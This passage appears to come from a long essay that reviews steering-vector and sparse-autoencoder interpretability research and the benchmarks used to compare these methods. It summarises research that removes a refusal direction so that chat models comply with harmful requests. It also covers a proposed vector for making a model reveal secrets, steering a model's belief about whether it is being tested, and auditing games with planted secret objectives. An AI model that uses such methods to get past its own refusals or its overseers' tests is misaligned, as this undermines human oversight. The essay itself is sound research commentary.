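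Averaging doesn't remove an unwanted property that consistently accompanies the wanted one. In White's collection of photographs, women smiled more often than men, so his smile vector also made faces look less masculine until he balanced the two groups.

### Weddings, anger and bad French

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the single-pair method to GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was already old by then. When five times the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" was added before layer 6, the model completed the prompt "I hate you because" with compliments. The paper usually shows the best of three samples, and its opening example was chosen from thirty.

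A better test used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

The group tested GPT-2-XL on sentences about the wedding and shipping industries, adding the difference between its activations for " weddings" and a blank space at layer 16. This multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on the wedding sentences and by 0.994 on the shipping sentences, so the vector improved the model's predictions of wedding text without noticeably worsening its predictions of the unrelated text. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied perplexity by 0.890 on the wedding sentences and 1.132 on the shipping sentences, so the vector was not equivalent to an extra word. The group acknowledged that nobody who wanted wedding text would write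 such a prompt, so the test did not compare the vector with good prompting.

Some steering vectors were surprisingly large. Multiplying the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" by ten made it nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to. The model's sentences became very rude but stayed coherent. A random vector as large as the original difference hardly changed the text.

Other vectors failed for no obvious reason. The lowercase pair "anger" and "calm" had little effect. The group could not make GPT-2-XL follow a conditional instruction to say a special phrase after the word "goose", and they did not find a vector for speaking French in an hour of trying. A reader later got French-looking text out of the smallest GPT-2 by combining 56 additions, but the text made little sense. The unmodified model wrote equally bad French when given a French prompt, so the failure to find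 a French vector may be partly due to the model.

Later work studied chat models and behaviors more relevant to safety. Rimsky's group steered Llama 2 toward and away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and refusal. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues computed the average difference in chat models' activations between requests the models refuse and requests they answer. They made the models comply with harmful requests by removing this one direction from the activations, much as Hilton's group had blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

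### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still make the desired answer less likely on many questions. For example, if a vector raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers them by 1 on the other 40%, its average effect is +0.8.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that this happens often. They used mean-difference vectors like Rimsky's and measured how the log-odds changed on each question as they raised the coefficient. For most behaviors, the log-odds moved in the intended direction on average. But they moved the wrong way on many individual questions, and for some behaviors on close to half of them. Part of the apparent success was also unrelated to the behavior, because some vectors mainly made the model favor a particular answer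 label, such as "A" or "Yes".

Joschka Braun and colleagues looked into when this happens in a 2025 study of steering's unreliability. They tried seven kinds of prompt for computing the vectors. Each kind helped on average, and each often backfired on single inputs. Vectors worked better when the differences between the training pairs pointed in similar directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

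cos = (*d*₁·*d*₂) / (|*d*₁| |*d*₂|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the two differences in the niceness example, (1, 3) and (1, −3), it is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so given Braun's result, we would expect any steering vector made from them to work poorly.

That result is valuable for the linear representation hypothesis because researchers can measure the agreement between training pairs before they steer anything. This reduces the risk of circular reasoning, in which they conclude that a concept has a direction just because steering works, or has none just because it fails.

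*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review of work by two research groups, reports that many steering methods often fail outside their training setup. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used only a handful of models. Results varied greatly from model to model.

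### Gemini and the better prompt

Turner later joined Google DeepMind, where he and Kurzeja tested steering on Gemini 1.5, then one of the company's main models. Mean-difference vectors had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested they would not work on 1.5. Turner and Kurzeja therefore used gradient descent to train a vector so that adding it would make correct multiple-choice answers more likely and subtracting it would make incorrect ones more likely.

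They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA for training and tested the results on others. They compared the vector with putting the same 256 examples in the prompt, and with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters. Google then released an updated version of Gemini 1.5, and they repeated the comparison. These are the scores for the smaller model, Flash:

| Method | First version | Updated version |
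|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | About 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | About 92% | At least 95% |

The vector did slightly better on the updated model than on the first one, but it lost to examples in the prompt because the updated model had become much better at learning from them. A team at Google that had strongly preferred steering to a written instruction also reversed its preference after the update.

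In early tests, the vector seemed to raise the score on one part of another benchmark, HaluEval, from 25% to 56%, but the researchers then discovered that they had swapped the correct and incorrect labels. They also concluded that the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA were poor, so the vector might only have taught the model to spot patterns in how people had written the answers. Kurzeja and Turner called the result largely negative and ended the project.

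This result is evidence against replacing prompting with steering, and the benchmark AxBench has since supported the same conclusion on other models. The result is much weaker evidence about how networks store concepts, because a good prompt could be a better way to get truthful answers even if a direction for them exists and works exactly as the linear representation hypothesis implies.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. In *Shifting Perspectives* (2026), Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight vectors for kinds of social bias, such as age and race, and these beat prompting in every comparison they reported. The average improvement was 12.8% on the benchmark used to tune the vectors, 8.3% on a second and 1% on a third. This drop suggests that much of the benefit may again depend on staying close to the training data.

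### Persona vectors

Anthropic's work on persona vectors, published by Runjin Chen and others in 2025, uses steering vectors for tasks that are hard to do with a prompt. The method starts with the name and description of a trait, such as "evil". A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions likely to reveal it. The vector is the average activation during answers that show the trait minus the average during answers that don't.

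The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on various datasets, some of which contained wrong or harmful answers. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along each vector. This shift correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the models then showed. But the shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so the vectors don't separate the traits cleanly.

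They also found that adding the "evil" vector *during* fine-tuning made the finished model less evil. If the vector already supplies the shift that training on the bad data would produce, the parameters need to change less, and the researchers remove the vector after training. Adding the vector during fine-tuning harmed the models' general abilities less than subtracting it from a model that had already acquired the trait.

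### Steering around a curve

All these methods move activations in a straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a case where a straight line is the wrong path. Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations for the seven answers formed a rough circle, with neighboring days next to each other. The probabilities the model gave to the days had the same circular arrangement.

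Suppose the days lie evenly on a perfect circle and we want to move the model gradually from Monday to Friday. Halfway there, it should be at Wednesday. But the straight line between Monday and Friday cuts across the circle, and its midpoint lies at a distance of

cos(½ × 3 × 360°/7) = 0.22

radii from the center. That is far from every day, and if anything slightly nearer to the weekend than to Wednesday. In the real model, the straight path made words that are not days of the week likely, while a path along the circle passed through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order.

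Goodfire also ran the experiment in reverse, ignoring the shape of the activations and searching for edits that would move the output probabilities smoothly through the week. These edits traced nearly the same curve as the activations, which is good evidence that the model uses the circle. Goodfire reports similar structures for months, letters and ages.

This contradicts the assumption that one direction per concept is always sufficient. Calling it a refutation of the broader linear representation hypothesis would be too strong, because a circle fits in a plane, which two directions are enough to describe. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a parallel project from the same year, proposes detecting and steering a model's belief about whether it is being tested, a use more obviously relevant to safety.

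### What a working vector is evidence of

Turner's group considered steering better evidence for linear features than probing, with some reason. Adding the "Love" vector changed what GPT-2-XL wrote, and larger coefficients usually changed it more.

But part of this success was inevitable. If *g* is the log-probability of some text and *v* is a small vector, calculus gives

*g*(*h* + *v*) ≈ *g*(*h*) + ∇*g*·*v*

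where ∇*g* is the gradient, which records how *g* changes with each activation. Unless the gradient is zero, some direction raises *g*, whatever the network is like inside. For any single input, then, a helpful vector was bound to exist. The surprise was that one vector, which the group computed from two unrelated prompts, worked on many inputs and at sizes far beyond those for which the approximation holds.

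GPT-2's design explains a little of this. Before each layer uses the activations, the model rescales them to a standard size. If the vector is ten times as large as the original activations, roughly 10/11 of what the layer receives comes from the vector, and increasing it further makes little difference. This explains how an "Anger" vector with a coefficient of 2,000 could still produce readable text, but not why a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced gibberish. The group had no explanation for that either. *Isolating Vector Additions* examines which properties a network must have for such additions to work.

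One reader argued that a steering vector can put a network into a state no ordinary input would produce, so it may show how people can adapt the network rather than how the network normally works. Goodfire's results give this some support, because the straight path left the circle and produced answers the model would not normally give.

Proponents of shard theory took steering as a sign of values that depend on context. Commenting on Turner's work, Julian Schulz argued that an agent's parameters store its general behavior, while its activations store information about its current situation. If the agent has several shards and the situation determines which one is active, the current goal is part of that information, and changing the activations should change the goal.

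The argument is sound, but supporters of rival theories could accept nearly all of it. In any network, everything specific to the current input passes through the activations. GPT-2-XL writes angrily after an angry prompt, so some pattern of activations must produce angry text, whether or not the model has shards. GPT-2-XL is also an odd place to look for shards, since it learned to predict text and never received a reward for achieving anything. The wedding and anger vectors changed the topic and tone of its text, which are not obviously values.

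Some people value steering without relying on a theory of what the vectors represent. One reader of the GPT-2 results called them the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, and lowered his probability of an AI catastrophe by about a percentage point. His reason was that the field needed more ways to make models behave as people choose. Within weeks he decided that training models on human feedback was more impressive for what it could make them do, but he still thought steering had opened up more promising research directions. He also objected to the name "algebraic value editing", because nobody knew what a model's values were. Turner had already begun to drop the name for that reason, and the group's post *ActAdd* describes "activation addition" as a replacement for a "more theory-laden" term.

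### Did shard theory predict steering?

Turner once listed three conditions that together would be enough for a vector to make a model more helpful: the model already contains circuitry for being helpful, some direction engages that circuitry without disrupting the rest, and two prompts exist whose activations differ mainly along that direction. He thought the second condition was probably true if shard theory was true.

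This connects the theory to the technique only loosely. If a vector failed, a supporter of the theory could blame the choice of prompts, as the group reasonably did when it could not find a French vector. Just before the language-model results, Turner also admitted that he was "(theoretically) confused why any of this works". He could not explain why information about the corner wasn't entangled with information about the maze's walls, or why adding ten times the top-right vector still gave roughly sensible behavior. His confusion suggests that shard theory had not implied the result. The theory gave him a reason to try the experiment, but his confidence came mostly from the maze experiments.

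Turner also asked his readers how likely it was that at least one such vector would work in a language model. One answered 90%. Another, who had just explained the top-right vector without any shards, answered 85%. On that reader's account, the mouse has one fixed utility function, and the vector only changes its perception of the maze. This reader was thinking in terms of a single objective, yet was more confident of success than Turner, who was at 65%. The comparison is imperfect, because the readers' question was easier and they knew that the group had already begun work on GPT-2. Still, it is hard to find anyone whose framework made success unlikely.

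If steering vectors had never worked in any language model, the failure would have been hardest to reconcile with the linear representation hypothesis. Its supporters would have had to explain why adding differences between prompts failed when the same arithmetic worked for words and faces. But they could have replied that people had tried concepts the models didn't use, just as Nanda had found that the Othello model didn't represent discs as black and white.

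In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer. Turner responded by claiming credit for foreseeing the importance of steering, and has since called this his most successful prediction.

There is a good case for him. He wrote down a probability in January 2023, based on a few mazes, when by his account many of his colleagues were incredulous. He published it, along with the dates on which he had changed his mind, before his own group's language-model results and before Li's and Zou's. He then did the experiments himself and later published the Gemini result that went against him.

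The case against Turner mostly concerns his forecast. In 2024 he described the 60% in it as his credence that the technique would be "a big deal" for language models. The recorded claim was only that it could quickly remove or modify their values, and he had added that whether it worked well, deeply or reliably was another question. The reliability studies suggest that this was the harder question. He also recalled making the forecast well before anyone ran steering vectors in language models, but Subramani's group had done so in 2022, as Turner's own group acknowledged. Turner's group could claim novelty for computing the vectors from prompts, without optimization. Anthropic took the direction for Golden Gate Claude from a sparse autoencoder, which is a different method.

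The numbers are also modest. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a 60% forecast that comes true scores −0.51, against −0.69 for a coin toss. His March 4 figure of 35% would have scored −1.05. If his colleagues would have said 10%, his 60% gave the outcome six times the probability theirs did, but they don't seem to have recorded any figures.

Another of his forecasts about steering was wrong. He gave a 75% chance that a wedding vector would stop working if he used only some of its 1,600 numbers, because he expected the shortened vector to point in an extremely different direction. The shortened vector still worked, and with one prompt, using 70% of the numbers produced more wedding talk than using all of them. Geometry helps explain this. If a vector's length is spread evenly over its numbers, keeping a fraction *f* of them gives a vector whose cosine with the original is √*f*. Keeping half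 gives a cosine of about 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees, whereas two random vectors with 1,600 numbers are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

Turner also made a forecast about an experiment that would test the conjecture more severely than the wedding and bridge examples do. Tristan Hume had suggested telling a capable model to keep a secret unless someone gives a password, checking that it does so, and then looking for a vector that makes it reveal secrets in many situations. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could do this within eight months of work. The vector would target a disposition that the model has instructions to maintain, which is much closer to what Turner had meant by a value.

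## Benchmarks that score rival methods on one task

Turner's forecast about secrets concerns one technique. To compare several techniques, machine-learning researchers usually set up a common task. They publish training data, let any number of teams compete, and have a referee score every entry on test data the teams haven't seen. The teams don't have to agree on why a method works.

The approach owes part of its popularity to the history of machine translation. In the 1960s, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs judged that the field's researchers were too impressed by theories and had achieved too little, and American funding nearly vanished for decades. Funding returned in the 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to run contests with hidden test data. The linguist Mark Liberman, who named the approach, says that error rates in such contests typically fall by a steady percentage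 each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. But a winning method isn't always useful. The team that best predicted Netflix viewers' choices of films won $1 million, but Netflix never used its algorithm.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) set up a common task for steering two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They intervened at two layers of each model. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. A language model had written each label from texts on which the autoencoder feature was active. Most of the competing methods could learn from 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

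One half of the benchmark measures how well a method detects a concept in a text. The score is the probability that the method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some texts without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense.

The other half tests steering. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it toward the concept, and a second language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

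score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any mark is 0 the score is 0, so a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept earns nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions for each concept and reported the best one's score on the other half. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
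| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning a small edit to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
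| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detecting and steering. On the smaller model, its average score of 0.57 came close to prompting's 0.71, but on the larger model it slipped to 0.52 while prompting rose to 1.07. This resembles the Gemini result, where a better model made steering less worthwhile.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model. The direction that best predicts whether a text is about weddings does not necessarily make a model write about them. Similarly, using the labeled examples to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

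The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that only counts words, without access to the network, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute the program's score to regularities in the machine-written examples. A method can therefore score very well on detection without revealing much about how the network represents a concept.

Linear artificial tomography, from Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering, did worse on AxBench than a plain difference in means. It takes the principal component of differences between pairs of activations. AxBench formed the pairs at random, so only about half of them contrasted a text that had the concept with one that lacked it. Carefully matched pairs might have given a better result.

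The sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues concede that their poor scores are partly due to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. A label also describes what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write. For the smaller model, the autoencoders were trained on activations from the base version, but the benchmark steered the instruction-tuned version.

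### Choosing better features

Dana Arad and others argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders steer well if researchers select the right features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) built on that work in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the features' machine-written labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely active in other posts. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, then kept the best matches.

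Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result on several of the forums. Randomly chosen features with their original labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found, so an unnoticed change in the test did not cause the improvement. Features selected by the new procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, which suggests that the choice of feature had been part of the problem.

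I think this shows that AxBench underestimated how well a good autoencoder feature can perform, but it does not show that autoencoders perform as well as LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen used concepts they had already matched well to a feature, while the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler. LoRA might have scored higher for the same reason, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not test it on those concepts.

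They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose a strength for each. According to Wu and colleagues, AxBench already chose a separate strength for each concept, so this probably explains little of the difference.

Prompting still did better in both studies. Jørgensen and Hansen find the comparison somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it mainly to researchers, who can use it to check whether a feature has the effect its label implies.

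### Chess and Othello as answer keys

All such comparisons are difficult because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using board games. They took Li and colleagues' Othello network and a network of the same design trained on 16 million human chess games, and trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each. Earlier work had shown that both networks represent the board, so a good autoencoder should find features that correspond to what is on the board.

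Their answer key had 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. They used only positions with white to move, so that "mine" and "white" always meant the same thing. They then defined two scores, both based on F1, which combines precision (how often an active feature is right) with recall (how many of the real cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

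Coverage takes the F1 of the best single feature for each property and averages it over all properties. Board reconstruction combines features. It uses 1,000 games to find every feature with at least 95% precision for some property. On 1,000 other games, it predicts that a property is present whenever any of the features found for that property is active, calculates F1 for each board, and averages over the boards.

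The scores can be far apart. Suppose a white knight is on F3 in 30 of 100 positions. Three narrow features are each active in a different ten of those 30 and nowhere else. A broad feature is active in all 30 and in ten positions where the knight is not on F3.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each narrow feature | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Broad feature | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |

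Coverage for this property is 0.86, or 0.50 if the autoencoder lacks the broad feature. Reconstruction excludes the broad feature because its precision is too low, but the three narrow features together identify the knight correctly in all 100 positions.

The real autoencoders seem to have had many such narrow features. These are the best scores for each method:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
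|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The linear probes had the advantage of training on the correct answers, but their scores still show that the information was available as directions and that the autoencoders did not isolate it. Doubling the dictionary size improved the autoencoders' board scores, although both sizes had scored about equally on older measures of sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

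Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves, so an autoencoder gets no credit for finding a real feature that is not on their list. Autoencoders also assume that few features are active at once, and board games may fit that assumption poorly. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that far more features were active at a time in an Othello network than in language models. The autoencoder design that scores best on Othello could therefore score worse than its rivals on ordinary text.

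### SAEBench and its audit

Three members of the board-game team then joined other researchers to build a benchmark for language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. One measure tests whether features separate related facts, for example whether researchers can make a model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Another tests for feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for words starting with S, unexpectedly fails to activate on some of those words because more specific features activate instead.

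SAEBench showed that an autoencoder's quality can't be judged well by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features, which had been the usual test of a new design. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at the same time, were slightly worse at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures. Simpler baselines beat the autoencoders on several tasks. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

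In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a coauthor of SAEBench, checked whether its measures were reliable. Chanin reran them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked them during training, and tested some of them on artificial data with known features. Two measures failed badly. In some settings, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. On one version of the targeted probe perturbation measure, the average score was 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably show which was better.

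Matryoshka autoencoders had come first on five measures, including both that failed, so their lead now rests on the other three. The more reliable measures could distinguish very different designs but were poor at distinguishing small variations on one design. On several measures, a different one of four similar autoencoders scored highest in each of three training runs. Liberman's many small improvements are hard to accumulate if the score doesn't reflect them.

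In one popular measure, a language model describes a feature and then predicts from the description when the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that autoencoders fitted to networks with random parameters often score about as well on this measure as those fitted to trained networks. The board-game scores are much higher for trained networks than for random ones, which makes them more convincing despite their narrow subject.

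### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of methods on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. Teams can develop their methods on public data, but final scores come from a private test set.

Part of the benchmark concerns circuits, the components and connections in a network that do most of the work on a task. In one task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary". The test keeps a proposed circuit intact and gives the rest of the network the activations it would have had on a different input. If *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, the circuit's faithfulness is

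(*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing intact)) / (*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing intact))

For example, if *m* is 4 for the whole network, −2 with no components intact and 2.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75. The benchmark calculates this for circuits of many sizes, so a method does well if it finds small circuits that account for most of the behavior. The best methods either estimated the importance of each component or trained a mask to select the ones to keep.

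The rest of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Researchers use each method to identify features for the variable, then replace the values of those features with values from another question. If the features are right, the model's answer should change exactly as it would if the variable had changed. Distributed alignment search, which uses labeled examples to learn suitable directions, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the network's ordinary activations.

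Later entries improved on this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a contest using the same benchmark, in which methods that used nonlinear functions were substantially better at locating variables, and combining several methods helped with finding circuits.

### When a low score counts against a theory

The autoencoders lost to difference in means, linear probes and distributed alignment search, which also look for directions, so these results are not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis could be true even if no algorithm could find the directions without labels.

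*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated artificial activations by adding up known directions, so the hypothesis that activations are sums of directions was true by construction. Autoencoders trained on these activations still had some of the weaknesses seen on language models, including features that worked poorly for probing. If autoencoders often fail even when the hypothesis is true, their failure on a real model is only weak evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

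The success of nonlinear methods in the BlackboxNLP contest is more relevant. If a network stores a variable as a direction, a nonlinear method should do little better than a linear one. But a nonlinear method can also compute something that the network never represents in that form, as Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes probably did with the colors of Othello discs. Researchers could decide between these explanations by looking for a simple redefinition of the variable that lets a linear method do equally well.

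AxBench has clearer implications for representation engineering, whose supporters offer it as a way to control models. Anyone who adopted it because they expected it to control a model better than a prompt should now be less confident. The results don't weaken the narrower claim that models have a direction for honesty.

### A team that changed course

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment", partly because of a comparison of this kind. Several of its members had invested heavily in the technique, having helped to build Gemma Scope. To find out whether it was worthwhile, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and linear probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. The linear probes did better.

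AxBench had appeared two months earlier, but the decision was based at least partly on the team's own test. The parallel work probably included *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. That study looked for situations where autoencoders should have an advantage, such as finding misleading correlations or mistakes in a dataset. Autoencoders seemed promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

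A fair test should produce this kind of revision. The team chose a task on which it hoped its tool would help, compared the tool with a strong alternative, and acted on the result. But it revised only its opinion of a tool. It praised linear probes as effective and needing little compute, and they depend on directions as much as autoencoders do.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, researchers from the probing study wrote that, despite the results, it was still reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of autoencoders, as long as nobody took this to mean that the current ones were great. *EIS XIII*, a commentary on Anthropic's work up to May 2024, had already criticized the company for not showing that its autoencoders were more useful in practice than simpler methods.

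### Searching for a planted objective

None of these benchmarks scores claims about what a model is trying to do, so their results could do little to support or undermine shard theory or the theory of mesa-optimization. An auditing game comes closer to scoring such claims. One team trains a model to pursue a secret objective, and other teams try to discover it, perhaps with different tools or access to the model. The first team knows the objective, so it can mark the others' reports right or wrong.

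Mueller and colleagues used the same principle on a smaller scale by training a network to contain a known circuit and checking which methods found it. But in an auditing game, the results depend on the investigators' skill as well as their tools. If a team with access to activations beats a team that can only talk to the model, the winning team may just be more skilled. Having several teams use each set of tools would help separate the two effects.

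Even a perfect auditing tool would not show which theory of goals is right, because the organizers planted the objective, and the theories disagree about what ordinary training produces. A contest to test the theories would use agents without planted goals and ask supporters of each theory to predict the agents' behavior in new situations. Brown and Young's 298 maze agents would be an easy place to start. The organizers could train another hundred, publish only their training histories, and score each forecast logarithmically once the agents had made their choices.

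## Who reused, cited and answered whom

Nobody seems to have run a contest of that kind, so the camps' publications are the best evidence of how far they have worked together. Groups can share an object by studying the same network or game, or share a measure by scoring their results the same way. They can also answer each other's claims, which takes the most effort and is the only kind of contact that directly tests a theory.

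### Borrowed networks

Turner's group picked the 5×5 maze agent from the series that Langosco and colleagues had trained, because it expected that one to be interesting. Each training run took about 30 hours on a V100, a chip then common in AI research, so training the 15 agents available to the group would have taken about 450 hours. Langosco and colleagues had themselves adapted their games from Procgen, a public collection that Hilton helped to create, and their training code from another researcher's.

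Nanda got his main Othello results in about 20 hours over a weekend. He said the project would have been impossible if Kenneth Li had not released the network, data and code.

Using the same network also makes a disagreement easier to settle. If Nanda had trained his own network and found that it stored the board linearly, Li's group could have replied that the two networks had learned different things. Because he used theirs, the comparison did not depend on the auxiliary assumption, in Duhem's sense, that two networks had learned the same thing.

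The disadvantage of borrowing a network is that it comes with its maker's design choices. Nanda notes that Li's network inherited dropout from MinGPT, the code Li's group built on. The dropout may have made the network harder to analyze. A network that researchers choose because it looks interesting may also be unusual. Turner's group partly addressed this by later checking other agents from the same series.

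Li, Wattenberg and their coauthor David Bau commented on Nanda's Othello work, and Wattenberg then coauthored the paper by Nanda and colleagues. Andrew Lee ran all of that paper's experiments and discovered that the network represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When he subtracted the direction for one flipped disc, the average number of errors on the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

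The maze work shows no such exchange. None of Langosco's coauthors is an author of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* or appears in its acknowledgments. The two groups may have talked privately, but the paper records only that one used the other's networks.

Sharing a measure was less common. Nanda and colleagues used Li's editing test and counted errors the same way, so their results are directly comparable with his. Langosco and colleagues took their formal definition of goal misgeneralization from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others on telling agents from devices. David Krueger, who joined the project after the first preprint, suggested using it, and Orseau then ran the calculation. But Armstrong's group measured CoinRun failures differently from Langosco's, and Turner's group used its own regressions, so their numbers are hard to compare.

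### What four papers cite

Reference lists give some idea of how often researchers engage with other frameworks. The table covers four papers from 2022 and 2023 and groups citations by purpose.

| Paper | Earlier work from another framework | What the paper does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Hubinger's group on learned optimization | Discusses it and distinguishes goal misgeneralization from it |
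| | Arguments that capable agents seek power | Lists them as a reason for concern |
| | Hilton's group on CoinRun | Borrows a warning about interpreting one kind of image |
| *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* | Langosco's group | Uses its networks and its term for the failure |
| | Shah's group on goal misgeneralization | Lists it |
| | Causal scrubbing, a method for testing interpretability hypotheses | Uses its idea of swapping in activations from other inputs |
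| | Hilton's group and other interpretability work | Lists it |
| | Li's inference-time intervention | Lists it |
| Li and colleagues | None | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | Li's first Othello study | Uses its network and test, and disputes its main description |
| | Steering work by Turner's and Li's groups | Lists it |

In five of the ten entries, the paper only lists the other group's work. In three, it borrows a network, a method or a practical tip. In the other two, it discusses the other group's account. Only Nanda and colleagues test a claim and reject it. Langosco and colleagues discuss mesa-optimization mainly to say they have not demonstrated it.

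Four papers are a small sample, and I chose them because they are central to the CoinRun, maze and Othello work. Only the maze paper covers steering, so the table shows little about how researchers who steer language models cite each other. Sorting the work into frameworks also took some judgment. I counted Li's probing and Nanda's mechanistic interpretability as different frameworks, but they share many tools. If they count as one, the table contains no direct answer from one framework to another.

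Some citations are missing for reasons other than neglect. Li and colleagues had little reason to discuss mesa-optimization because they made no claim about goals. Their debate was over whether a network trained to predict sequences can learn more than surface statistics, and they cite critics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Langosco and colleagues could not have cited shard theory by name in the first version of their paper, which they published before the name existed.

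The maze paper's omissions are harder to explain. It studies the "internal objectives" of a trained network but does not cite Hubinger's 2019 paper, although Turner had asked forecasters whether the same network had a "single mesa objective". It also cites nothing on shard theory, and it mentions Quintin Pope, one of the theory's founders, only in the acknowledgments. A reader of the group's earlier online results said he couldn't see how they related to shard theory, and Turner replied that most of the connection would come in a later post.

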